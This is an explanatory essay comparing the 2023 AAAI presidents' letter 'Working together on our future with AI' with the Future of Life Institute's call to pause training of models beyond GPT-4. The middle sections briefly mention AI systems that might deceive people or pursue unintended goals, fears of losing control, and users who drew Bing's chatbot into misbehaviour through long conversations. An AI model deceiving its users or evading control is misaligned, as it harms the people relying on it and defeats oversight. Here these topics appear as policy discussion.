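# The April 2023 letter by AAAI leaders, "Working together on our future with AI", and the call for a six-month pause

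## The pause letter and the scientific society whose leaders wrote next

In the spring of 2023, two open letters about artificial intelligence came out within days of each other. In the first, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In the second, "Working together on our future with AI", nineteen past, present and incoming presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked researchers, companies and governments to work together to develop the technology responsibly. The AAAI letter does not mention a pause, and at least one of its signatories had also signed FLI's letter, though some readers have taken it as the research establishment's answer to the proposed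 pause.

### GPT-4 and the alarm of March 2023

FLI's letter was prompted by GPT-4, a large language model that the company OpenAI released in mid-March 2023. A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text and uses them to continue whatever a user types. Developers make one in a training run, a long computation on many specialised chips, and discover much of what it can do only by testing it afterwards. Because FLI was worried about unpredictable abilities, it focused on the training run, which takes place before anyone has a product to inspect.

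GPT-4 could hold a human-like conversation, compose songs and summarise long documents, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI made the stronger claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's technical report and a paper by Microsoft researchers, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Eric Horvitz, a former AAAI president who would soon sign the AAAI letter, co-wrote the Microsoft paper. Models have since become much more capable. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, and by late 2026 the strongest systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

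The pace of competition alarmed people as much as GPT-4 did. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the chatbot that preceded GPT-4, only in late 2022, and Reuters reported that rival companies had since rushed to launch similar products. Shani Murray, writing for the University of California, collected reactions from researchers at its Irvine campus. Dourish, who directed a centre for responsible technology there, argued that market competition rewarded the behaviour FLI was complaining about, and that different ownership rules might be the remedy. A colleague, Singh, worried that a few companies held most of the technology.

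### What FLI asked for

The central request in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter calls for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories cannot put it in place quickly, the letter says, governments should impose a moratorium.

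The conditions address two risks of pausing. A laboratory that stops alone loses ground to those that carry on, and one that relies on a rival's promise to stop has no protection if the rival cheats. In the letter, FLI did not explain how to verify a pause or define "more powerful than GPT-4", though in its published answers to questions it suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. FLI also did not set a deadline after which a voluntary pause would count as having failed, or a length for the moratorium.

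The pause was to last at least six months, and another passage in the letter suggests a longer restriction. FLI wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence should increase with the size of the potential effects. Read strictly, this condition would continue to apply after six months if that confidence were still lacking.

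FLI also said that laboratories and independent experts should use the pause to write a shared set of safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, which outside experts would rigorously audit and oversee. Systems that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard taken from criminal law. In a footnote, FLI claimed ample legal precedent for this standard, but the example it gave, the OECD's AI principles, sets a weaker one, requiring only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk".

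FLI cited OpenAI to justify the timing. The company had recently written that a time might come when outsiders should review future systems before training begins, and when the leading projects should agree to slow the growth of the computing power they used. FLI agreed and wrote, "That point is now."

In the letter, FLI called for a step back from the race towards ever larger models whose inner workings nobody can understand and whose abilities nobody can predict. It stated explicitly that it was not seeking a pause on "AI development in general". Work on existing systems, including GPT-4, could continue, and FLI wanted researchers to concentrate on making them more accurate, safe, interpretable and trustworthy.

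Alongside the pause, FLI wanted developers and policymakers to speed up the building of institutions to govern AI. At a minimum it asked for:

- capable new regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power
- watermarks and records of origin, to help people tell synthetic material from real and to trace leaked models
- a robust system of audits and certification
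- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical research on AI safety
- well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

FLI introduced this list with the words "in parallel", and nothing on it depends on a halt to training. A government could create a regulator or fund safety research while the laboratories kept training models. A person could support everything on the list and still think the pause a mistake, so any comparison with the AAAI letter has to treat the pause and the list separately.

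According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts and the heads of several nonprofits. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The other signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign.

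Reuters counted more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute had 27,565 on 5 May, and its web page showed 31,810 in August 2026, so nearly nine in ten people who signed did so in about the first six weeks. Because the institute invited the public to sign through its website, the totals measure general support and are weak evidence of what AI researchers in particular thought.

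### The order of events, and the other replies

The pause letter is dated 22 March, but the public argument began a week later. Bloomberg Law's *Rosy AI Outlook Takes Dark Shift* (2023) puts publication on 29 March. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) describes the technology world as "abuzz" over the letter that day. Few people there expected a voluntary slowdown or a government order soon. The AAAI letter followed in April. People who describe it as coming days after the call for a pause are counting from 29 March.

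By then the pause letter had already drawn opposing criticisms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wrote in *Time* on 29 March that FLI had not gone far enough and should have asked for an indefinite halt. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, came first in FLI's list of supporting research, but its authors accused FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype". In a response published by the DAIR Institute, they argued that hypothetical scenarios distracted from harms already under way, such as surveillance and the exploitation of workers who help to train the models.

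On 6 April, *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, presented the debate as one between the FLI and DAIR letters and did not mention the AAAI letter. It also noted that the two sides had much in common. Both wanted more regulation and better ways to trace AI systems and their products, and both worried about intensifying competition between companies and countries.

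Industry figures were less enthusiastic. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that there were "no literal proposals in the actual moratorium", only a suggestion that people get together and work on the issue. He was wrong about the letter as a whole, which included a fairly specific list of governance measures. His criticism was more accurate for the safety protocols, because FLI left their content entirely to the people who would write them.

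OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in mid-April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that an early version had wrongly described OpenAI as already training GPT-5, and that the company would not start for some time. If so, a six-month pause would have delayed the leading laboratory less than one would have expected from the public argument, though OpenAI could still have been training other systems that a pause would have stopped. On 12 April FLI published policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*, to go with the letter.

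### AAAI and what its presidents do

The AAAI letter came from leaders of a nonprofit scientific society, which researchers founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. AAAI runs conferences, including a large annual one, publishes their proceedings and a quarterly magazine, and awards grants and scholarships. FLI is much younger. Bloomberg Law describes it as newly formed in January 2015, when it brought AI experts to Puerto Rico for a long weekend. FLI is a campaigning organization. AAAI does some outreach to governments, but its bylaws do not allow attempts to influence legislation to be a substantial part of its activities.

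The same bylaws make the president the society's principal executive officer, who supervises its affairs and chairs meetings of its members and of its governing body, the Executive Council. Members elect a president-elect, who serves two years before becoming president for two years and then past president for two more. AAAI has used this six-year cycle since 1985. A president has therefore won a vote among fellow researchers, which gives a president's signature on a letter some standing.

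The letter was not AAAI policy, because the society's corporate powers belong to its Executive Council. In the text AAAI published, the nineteen signatories wrote as researchers who had served in leadership positions and added that their views were not necessarily those of their institutions. But AAAI included the letter among its own announcements, so it was hardly a private communication.

### The 2009 study at Asilomar

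The society's leaders had examined fears of losing control of AI long before GPT-4. In 2008 Horvitz, then AAAI's president, commissioned a study of the field's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who later became president. According to AAAI, the study's remit included reviewing concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and the prospect of machines that match or surpass human intelligence. The panel had 25 members, including the chairs, and seven of them later signed the 2023 letter. After months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

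The panel's interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described overall scepticism about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The subgroup on the subject suggested that researchers explain to the public why such outcomes were unlikely, and that attention return to nearer and more practical problems. The panelists still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, to minimise surprises. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and technical work on how likely one was.

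Two other subgroups dealt with more immediate issues. One looked at privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and systems that could explain their reasoning. It also considered threats from criminals and hostile governments, and recommended researching defences before any attack happened, because future malware might study a person or an organisation at length and then act in secret. The other subgroup examined law and ethics, including who should pay when an autonomous system causes costly harm that nobody foresaw, and the consequences of machines displaying feelings they do not have.

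In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material, during a moratorium on that research. Horvitz and Selman said that they chose the site partly for this association with scientists' social responsibility. They added that the biologists had needed to act urgently because their field was developing fast. AI, in "stark contrast", had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing.

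This is the closest AAAI's leaders came in 2009 to the question FLI raised fourteen years later. They did not argue that a moratorium on AI would be wrong in principle. Their comparison with 1975 depended on speed, which could change. FLI's letter described such a change, and listed human cloning and human germline modification among the technologies that society had already paused.

Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the project of that name, a series of reviews based at Stanford University, to the AAAI panel. The research priorities that came out of FLI's first gathering in 2015 also cited the panel as an earlier effort to direct AI research towards the good of society.

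In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel generally felt the field needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside AI seemed alarmist. Five years on, Selman reported that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their view. Progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. By 5 May 2023, the Future of Life Institute listed Selman third among the prominent signatories of the pause letter, as a past president of AAAI.

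## What the AAAI letter asks for, compared with the pause letter

The AAAI letter is only five paragraphs long. In the text that AAAI published, the signatories begin by saying they want to give "a balanced perspective on managing the progress in the field" and want more researchers, government agencies, companies and members of the public to take part in shaping AI. They do not name the views they are balancing, and mention only that recent advances have caused "both excitement and concern".

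### Benefits, concerns and remedies

The AAAI letter begins with the benefits of AI. AI powers navigation systems, helps with thousands of cancer screenings a day and sorts billions of letters for the postal service. In the two years before the letter, it revealed the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins. People were also using it to improve hospital care, forecast the weather in fine detail, guide the development of new materials and give engineers ideas. The signatories expected larger changes in healthcare, climate, education and engineering.

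Most of these examples have little to do with GPT-4, which the AAAI letter does not mention. Its signatories were writing about the whole field. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed the pause letter, points out that FLI was concerned more narrowly with large, opaque generative models that only a few companies develop. A pause would not have affected the cancer screening or the postal sorting, so the list of benefits is a weak argument against one.

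The signatories then give five examples of their concerns: AI systems may make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, provide bad actors with new tools and affect jobs. All five were familiar by 2023, and a reader can accept them without holding any particular view about future systems. FLI's list includes some of the same concerns in more alarming terms. The AAAI signatories expected "an impact on jobs", while FLI asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs". FLI also asked about machines flooding information channels with propaganda, nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, and losing control of civilisation.

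The AAAI signatories look first to research for remedies. They say researchers in AI and other disciplines are already "hard at work" on the problems, and suggest that AI itself can sometimes provide "trusted oversight and guardrails" to reduce or eliminate failures. They also mention cryptography and the design of how people interact with computers, then policy work on standards, laws and regulations. They give no example of AI overseeing AI, and somebody would first have to establish that the overseeing system deserves trust. FLI wanted outside experts to do the checking. It was also more pessimistic, saying that the planning and management advanced AI requires was "not happening".

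### The requests, by addressee

The AAAI letter calls for a "constructive, collaborative, and scientific approach" with wide participation, and has requests for four groups.

**Governments** should:

- ensure that scientists have enough resources for research on large-scale models
- support research that combines technical and social questions about AI's wider influence
- encourage good practice in risk assessment
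- "insightfully regulate applications"
- thwart criminal uses

The AAAI letter asks technology companies to find ways to give university researchers access to their models, resources and expertise. It also asks them to be open about the technologies they develop and to share information about their work on safety, reliability, fairness and equity.

**Civil society organisations** and their members should contribute their views on AI's influence on society and on what society wants from it.

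The signatories say AAAI, its members and other AI researchers should expand their work on safety, ethics and social effects. They suggest rewarding and celebrating strong work on these subjects, and adding sessions on responsibility and ethics to the main conferences.

The letter introduces its requests to governments with "for example", so they are illustrations rather than a full programme. Several of the letter's requests would also benefit the signatories' own profession, because university researchers would get public resources from governments and access to models from companies. This interest does not make the requests wrong, since outsiders can hardly examine a model they cannot use.

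The request for resources is also ambiguous. "Research on large-scale models" could mean studying models that companies have already trained, which FLI's pause would have allowed and even encouraged. It could also mean giving scientists enough computing power to train their own very large models. FLI addressed its pause to "all AI labs", so publicly funded labs would also have had to refrain from training models more powerful than GPT-4.

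The table sets the two letters side by side.

| | AAAI letter | Pause letter |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Criminal uses only | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Who must act | Governments, technology companies, civil society, AI researchers and AAAI | All AI laboratories; governments if the laboratories do not pause quickly; developers and policymakers together on governance |
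| Deadline | None | Pause to start immediately and last at least six months; no date for the governance measures |
| What is regulated | Applications | Highly capable systems and large pools of computing power |
| Outside checks | None required; governments encourage risk assessment and companies share information | Independent experts audit the safety protocols; a wider system of auditing and certification |
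| Research funding | Resources for research on large-scale models; support for socio-technical research | Public funding for technical AI safety research |
| Access to models | University researchers get access to company models | No request for research access; tracking of leaked models |
| Risks named | Errors, bias, loss of privacy, bad actors, effects on jobs | Propaganda and untruth, mass automation, nonhuman minds that replace people, loss of control, economic and political disruption |
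| If nobody complies | No provision | Governments should impose a moratorium; no provision if they refuse |

### Regulating applications and regulating training

The biggest difference is what governments would regulate. Regulating an application means setting rules for a particular use of AI. For example, a health regulator might require a hospital to test a diagnostic program on its own patients before doctors rely on it, and a financial regulator might require a bank to explain why its software refused a loan. The same model could be strictly regulated in a clinic and barely regulated in a video game.

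Such rules don't have to mention AI. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Congress passed it before algorithms were widespread in healthcare, and it still governs how AI tools handle patients' data.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted governments to step in much earlier, while a developer was assembling the computing power to make a model. The pause letter has only a phrase on this, but FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) gives the details. Governments would require a comprehensive risk assessment before anyone could access large amounts of specialised computing power. They would also monitor data centres and make suppliers check who their customers were. Software built into the chips would alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs.

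FLI chose computing power because it is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms. Training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months, and few companies supply them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) still describes computing power as one of the most promising areas for verifying what leading developers do.

Which approach is better depends largely on the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules on use cannot deal with some of the most worrying risks, such as a system that deceives people or pursues goals its developers did not intend. Training may produce these properties, and the people who later use the model will generally be poorly placed to detect them. It makes little sense to put the legal duty on users if the system might defraud them.

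Errors, bias and threats to privacy, by contrast, depend heavily on where somebody uses a system and whose data it handles. Each letter's approach to regulation therefore fits the risks it lists. Whether readers find the AAAI proposal inadequate or FLI's excessive will depend on whether they think loss of control is a serious possibility.

"Bad actors" are the item on the AAAI list that is hard to address with rules on applications, because criminals will not follow them. This is presumably why the signatories separately asked governments to thwart criminal uses. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law regulated only uses, the police would have to respond to every case, while the developer that could have prevented many of them might face no consequences. A rule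 on the developer would probably work better in this case, even though the harm is an ordinary crime.

One problem with regulating training is deciding which training runs to cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers can estimate training computation before a model exists and that outsiders may be able to verify it. But computation is a weak guide to risk, partly because it doesn't reflect how a model is distributed and adopted, and the report advises against using it alone.

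Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that performs better when it has more computing time to work on a question. A far smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models in coding and mathematics. It would almost certainly have fallen outside a Californian bill that applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

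A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will be above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. These objections are strong against a permanent law with a fixed threshold, but weaker against the six-month pause FLI first asked for, because a threshold set at GPT-4 would not have become badly out of date in that time.

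Rules on applications can also be clumsy. A 2025 Texas bill would have required impact assessments wherever AI had a material effect on decisions about jobs, loans, healthcare and similar matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the wording was so broad that a business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The AAAI signatories asked for "insightful" regulation, which would presumably avoid this, but they did not say how to write it.

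Ball and Ramakrishnan propose mainly regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on it. Neither letter proposes this.

The two positions partly overlap. In *Policymaking in the Pause*, FLI also recommended independent audits for systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing, such as credit scoring, which is close to regulating an application. The AAAI signatories never argued against overseeing training. They mentioned "standards, laws, and regulations" in general terms, which could include a rule about training runs.

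### Common ground and omissions

Both letters call for public support for research, an active role for government, and safer, more reliable AI, but they differ on which research to fund. FLI asked for technical safety research, and its policy brief proposed that any national AI laboratories devote at least 25% of their resources to safety projects. The AAAI signatories did not reserve a share for safety and gave more attention to studying AI's social effects.

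The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also acknowledged harms like those on the AAAI list. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it wrote that AI systems of any capacity cause harms such as discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers, and that these deserve attention alongside the risks from more powerful systems.

The AAAI letter does not mention a pause, a moratorium, FLI, extinction or loss of control, although the signatories ask researchers to keep studying the "short-term and longer-term effects" of AI. That phrase could include loss of control, which an AAAI panel had discussed in 2009, but it could equally mean slow changes in employment or education. The main text of the pause letter does not use the word "extinction" either, though FLI's questions about minds that replace us come close to the idea.

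The AAAI letter does not mention a pause, but it does not oppose one either. Bart Selman signed both letters. Mathews (2023) reported in *Microsoft's chief scientific officer, one of the world's leading A.I. experts* that Eric Horvitz, who signed only the AAAI letter, doubted that a six-month pause would fix AI, but Horvitz said this in an interview, not in the letter.

The AAAI letter's lack of any deadline or means of enforcement matters more in practice. A company that refused to share its models with universities would not have broken a rule or missed a deadline, and nobody could have shown that it would not share them later. FLI's requests were also voluntary, but observers could at least tell whether a laboratory had announced a pause.

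### A laboratory and a hospital in May 2023

Suppose that in May 2023 a laboratory is about to start a training run larger than GPT-4's, and a hospital is already using a model to summarise patients' records.

Under the pause letter, the laboratory should not start until late September at the earliest, six months after the letter's date of 22 March. In the meantime, it should announce the pause publicly, join the work on shared safety protocols, and keep improving the models it already has.

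A laboratory might not know whether the pause applied to it. FLI suggested comparing training runs by the amount of computation they used, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, and FLI's own policy brief had to rely on an outside estimate. The pause would clearly cover a run ten times larger than GPT-4's, but a laboratory other than OpenAI could only guess whether it covered a run of about the same size. The pause letter had no legal force, so the laboratory could go ahead unless a government imposed a moratorium.

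Under the AAAI letter, the laboratory could start its training run on schedule. The signatories would ask it to be open about what it was building, share information about its safety work and find a way for university researchers to use its models. It could do most of this after training had finished. A government might encourage it to assess the risks beforehand, but the signatories did not specify when an assessment should take place or what should happen if the results were bad. Rules on applications would affect the laboratory mainly once customers wanted to use the finished model for something regulated. The laboratory could comply with both letters by delaying the run and opening its existing models to universities in the meantime.

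The pause would change very little for the hospital. FLI said in its answers to questions that the pause did not cover systems already on the market, so doctors could keep using the summaries, though they might have to wait longer for a better model. FLI's other proposals could affect the hospital more. Under FLI's policy brief, the developer of a general-purpose model would be strictly liable if the system harmed a patient, so the patient would not have to prove carelessness. The hospital could share the liability if the developer had authorised that use of the model.

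The AAAI proposal to regulate applications is aimed at cases like the hospital's. A regulator could require the hospital to measure how often the summaries leave out an allergy, check whether they are worse for some groups of patients, and have a doctor read each one before acting on it. Such rules would address errors, bias and privacy directly, and they could apply however much computation was used to train the model. But the signatories did not propose any particular rule, so in May 2023 the hospital would have had no new rule to follow until a government wrote one.

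## Who signed the letter, and whether it was read as a reply to the pause

Nineteen people signed the AAAI letter, and fourteen of them gave a university as their affiliation. Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, worked at IBM, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and Manuela Veloso at JPMorgan Chase's AI research arm. Martha Pollack and Patrick Hayes gave no affiliation. The earliest president among the signers, Ed Feigenbaum of Stanford, had led the society in 1980–81. Stephen Smith of Carnegie Mellon was due to succeed Rossi.

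AAAI's list of past officers has 26 presidents up to and including Rossi. Eighteen of them signed the letter, along with Smith. The other eight were Allen Newell, Marvin Minsky, Nils Nilsson, John McCarthy, Woodrow Bledsoe, Patrick Winston, Daniel Bobrow and David Waltz. They had all died before 2023, so every living president signed.

Such a complete turnout suggests that the text was easy to agree with. One of the nineteen signatories had publicly called for a pause and another considered it a distraction, so a letter that took a side would probably have lost one of them. The signatories may have left the pause out so that everyone would sign, although they did not explain in the letter how they drafted it. Nineteen current, former and future presidents are also not a representative sample of AI researchers, and AAAI surveyed the field more widely only in a later study.

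None of the nineteen signatories of the AAAI letter listed OpenAI, Google or Anthropic as an employer, though at least one listed Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. The prominent signatories of the pause letter included three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The two letters therefore did not divide academia from industry.

### A counterpoint or a second warning

The AAAI letter can be read as a counterpoint to the call for a pause. It came out soon after FLI's letter and promised "a balanced perspective", which implies that another perspective was unbalanced. The signatories also put the benefits of AI before its risks and asked for collaboration instead of the halt FLI wanted.

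Hardly anyone seems to have argued this in print, however, and two of the signatories passed up good opportunities to do so. When Mathews interviewed Horvitz for *Fortune* at the end of April, they discussed the pause letter at some length, but the published interview does not mention the AAAI letter. Horvitz may have brought it up, since *Fortune* edited the conversation for brevity. In July, AIhub (2023), a website about AI research, published a discussion of the "pause letters and risk statements" among six researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, another former AAAI president. None of them mentioned the AAAI letter, which Dietterich had signed three months earlier.

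The other reading, that the AAAI letter was a second warning from experts a few days after FLI's, is also only partly convincing. The signatories did list dangers and ask governments to regulate, but they wrote more about what AI was already doing well and did not say that any action was urgent.

Bart Selman signed both letters, which is the best evidence that the AAAI letter was not a rebuttal. He is unlikely to have joined an attack on a letter he had just endorsed. His signature on the pause letter is also more reliable than some of the others. Someone shared that letter on social media before its official release, and people added false names to it. The Future of Life Institute said on 31 March that it had improved its checks and that the names at the top of the list, where Selman's appears, were genuine.

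Selman is the only person confirmed to have signed both letters. Some accounts say Alan Mackworth, AAAI's president from 2005 to 2007, also signed both. He is not among the prominent signatories of the pause letter that the Future of Life Institute listed on 5 May 2023, but that list covers only a small fraction of the people who had signed by then, so he may still have signed it.

Support for the pause within AAAI's leadership went beyond Selman. Stuart Russell, Vincent Conitzer, Benjamin Kuipers and Paul Rosenbloom had all served on the society's governing council, and all four are on FLI's list of prominent signatories. Even if the AAAI letter was the establishment's reply to the call for a pause, several people from that establishment had already supported the pause.

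### Horvitz's objections and FLI's answers

Horvitz made the clearest case against the pause of any AAAI signatory. He told Mathews that he respected the people who had signed FLI's letter, found their concern reasonable, and liked the letter as an expression of discomfort with the speed of AI development. But he considered the pause "more of a distraction", for four reasons. FLI had published answers to similar objections a month earlier.

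He first said he was not sure a six-month pause was feasible. FLI thought only a very small number of developers would have to stop. It believed that the companies themselves would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. This describes the problem well but doesn't explain how to get the first company to commit. FLI also pointed to the halt in recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. That is a precedent for scientists stopping work they considered hazardous, but those scientists were not racing to sell products.

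Later in the interview, Horvitz said that telling companies to stop doing something would not easily control AI, because the technology was already open source. He gave the example of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which other developers had soon matched with open versions. This is a good argument about faked images but a weaker one against FLI's proposal, because very few organisations could afford a training run larger than GPT-4's.

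Events have mostly supported Horvitz on whether a pause was feasible. The laboratories did not pause, and Max Tegmark, FLI's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the letter to stop them. He said executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their request implies that these tools did not yet exist and that many people inside the laboratories had come to think they were worth having.

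Horvitz also called the pause "a very ill-defined request in some ways". He wanted to know which aspects of AI development should stop and why, and how the benefits and drawbacks of stopping compared with those of investigating more deeply. He was right that the request was vague. FLI partly answered the first question with a rough yardstick based on training computation, but it did not weigh the benefits against the drawbacks.

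He also thought that six months "doesn't really mean very much for a pause". FLI largely agreed that the time was short. It wrote that the governance measures in its letter would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped the pause would help create the political will for them. Its main aim for the six months was to get the competing companies to coordinate on how to proceed more safely.

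But FLI also relied on the pause being short. When critics said that a pause would let other countries catch up, it replied that six months was not long enough for that. A pause too short for other countries to catch up may also be too short to make the technology much safer. Six months could be enough for safety but not for catching up if agreeing on safety protocols is much quicker than building a rival to GPT-4, though FLI gave no reasons to think it is. Someone who accepted Horvitz's objection could just as well ask for a longer pause as for none.

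Horvitz preferred more knowledge, and "even an acceleration of research and development", to a pause. He wanted people to "jump in" and invest in understanding, guiding and regulating the technology. Much of this was compatible with FLI's letter, because researchers could have kept studying GPT-4, whose abilities Horvitz himself said nobody fully understood. Horvitz and FLI disagreed about whether researchers should also be learning from larger models in the meantime.

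Horvitz and FLI disagreed more deeply about how to find out whether a system is safe. Horvitz said that one of the best tests was to release it to a limited number of people and watch carefully. Some early users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had kept conversations going for a very long time to make it misbehave, including in ways that the company's own testers had not tried. FLI wanted confidence in a powerful system before anyone developed it.

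Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa who signed the pause letter, gave a reason for FLI's caution in an interview for *Why They're Worried*. He said that developers of ordinary software see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI there might be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". Horvitz's method is sensible for failures that a company can recover from, like Bing's, but it offers much less protection against a system that does irreversible damage the first time it fails.

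Horvitz's proposals were close to those in the AAAI letter. He favoured regulating actual uses of AI through agencies that already dealt with road safety, housing and employment, and he strongly supported giving academic researchers access to companies' models. He opposed releasing the models openly in their raw form, because so much work had gone into making them safer and more accurate. He therefore saw something like the AAAI programme as preferable to a pause, which makes him the best evidence for reading the letter as a counterpoint, though his interview does not show that the other eighteen signatories agreed.

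### The statement on extinction

Horvitz told Mathews that he was perhaps most concerned about people using AI for disinformation, manipulation and impersonation. He was least concerned about "science-fiction-centric notions" of AI taking over, though a month later he signed a statement about human extinction.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that it was released on 30 May 2023 with more than 350 signatories, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. At least three of the nineteen AAAI signatories have signed it: Horvitz, Selman and Mackworth.

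The statement was deliberately brief. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Fortune (2023) that a longer statement might obscure the core message and that "people might object to small details". He hoped the statement would lead to more thinking about policy, but it did not propose any policies. A person could therefore sign it while believing that a pause was impractical or that the AAAI letter had the better remedies.

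The statement is harder to reconcile with Horvitz's remark about science fiction. He might have changed his mind during May. He might also have thought a takeover unlikely but extinction so serious that even a small chance of it deserved attention. Or he might have been thinking of people using AI to cause a catastrophe, which the statement's wording does not exclude. In any case, his signature on the statement shows that signing the AAAI letter, with its mild list of risks, did not mean dismissing the extreme ones.

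Dietterich dismissed existential threats, or came close to it. In the AIhub discussion he agreed with critics who called them "a distraction and a diversion" from more immediate threats, and said that the risk was very hard to assess. He was more worried about deepfakes, cybersecurity and attacks that exploit human trust. He knew a woman who had received a call from people claiming to have kidnapped her daughter. They let her speak to what sounded like her daughter but was a synthetic voice, and it took about an hour to discover the fraud.

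Dietterich and Selman both signed the AAAI letter but disagreed about whether the risk of extinction should be a public priority. The letter's inclusion of "bad actors" in its list would have satisfied Dietterich, and its request to study AI's longer-term effects was broad enough to include Selman's concerns.

### Employers and donors

Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Microsoft had recently begun offering a search engine that ran on OpenAI's technology. A pause would not have affected that product, but it could have delayed the better models Microsoft hoped to use next, so Horvitz had a professional reason to oppose it. He also knew the systems unusually well, and Mathews noticed that a few Microsoft engineers had signed the pause letter, so working for the company did not determine a person's view. Horvitz's complaint about vagueness is easy to check against FLI's text,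 which supports it whatever his motives.

Dietterich said the organisations behind the pause letter and the extinction statement got most of their money from donors who worried about existential threats, and he compared the two texts to "fundraising letters that I get from politicians". He thought publishing such a letter was very much in FLI's interest. Reuters had identified the Musk Foundation as a major donor to FLI, and Elon Musk had signed the pause letter.

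The donors are a good reason to examine FLI's claims carefully, but Dietterich did not show that fundraising was its motive. An organisation that sincerely believed AI might be catastrophic would attract donors who shared that belief and would publish the same letter. He also thought that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others were "genuinely concerned", though he felt that other groups might be exploiting them.

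He also repeated critics' suspicion that companies such as OpenAI, by drawing attention to long-term threats, might encourage regulations that kept out new competitors, though he added that he did not know the people involved. The suspicion makes some sense for the extinction statement, which several chief executives signed and which, as Fortune pointed out, committed them to nothing. But it makes little sense for the pause letter, because OpenAI was the market leader and a halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have given its rivals a chance to catch up.

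University researchers also had an interest in a calmer public debate, as Microsoft had in uninterrupted training. In the same discussion, Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol worried that few people would want to enter a field with a reputation as an existential threat, and that years of work to bring in a broader community would suffer.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who wrote *Why They're Worried* for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that many people who signed FLI's letter either did not want the laboratories to stop for six months or did not expect them to. This makes the contrast between the two letters less sharp. Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails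 and spoke to 21 people.

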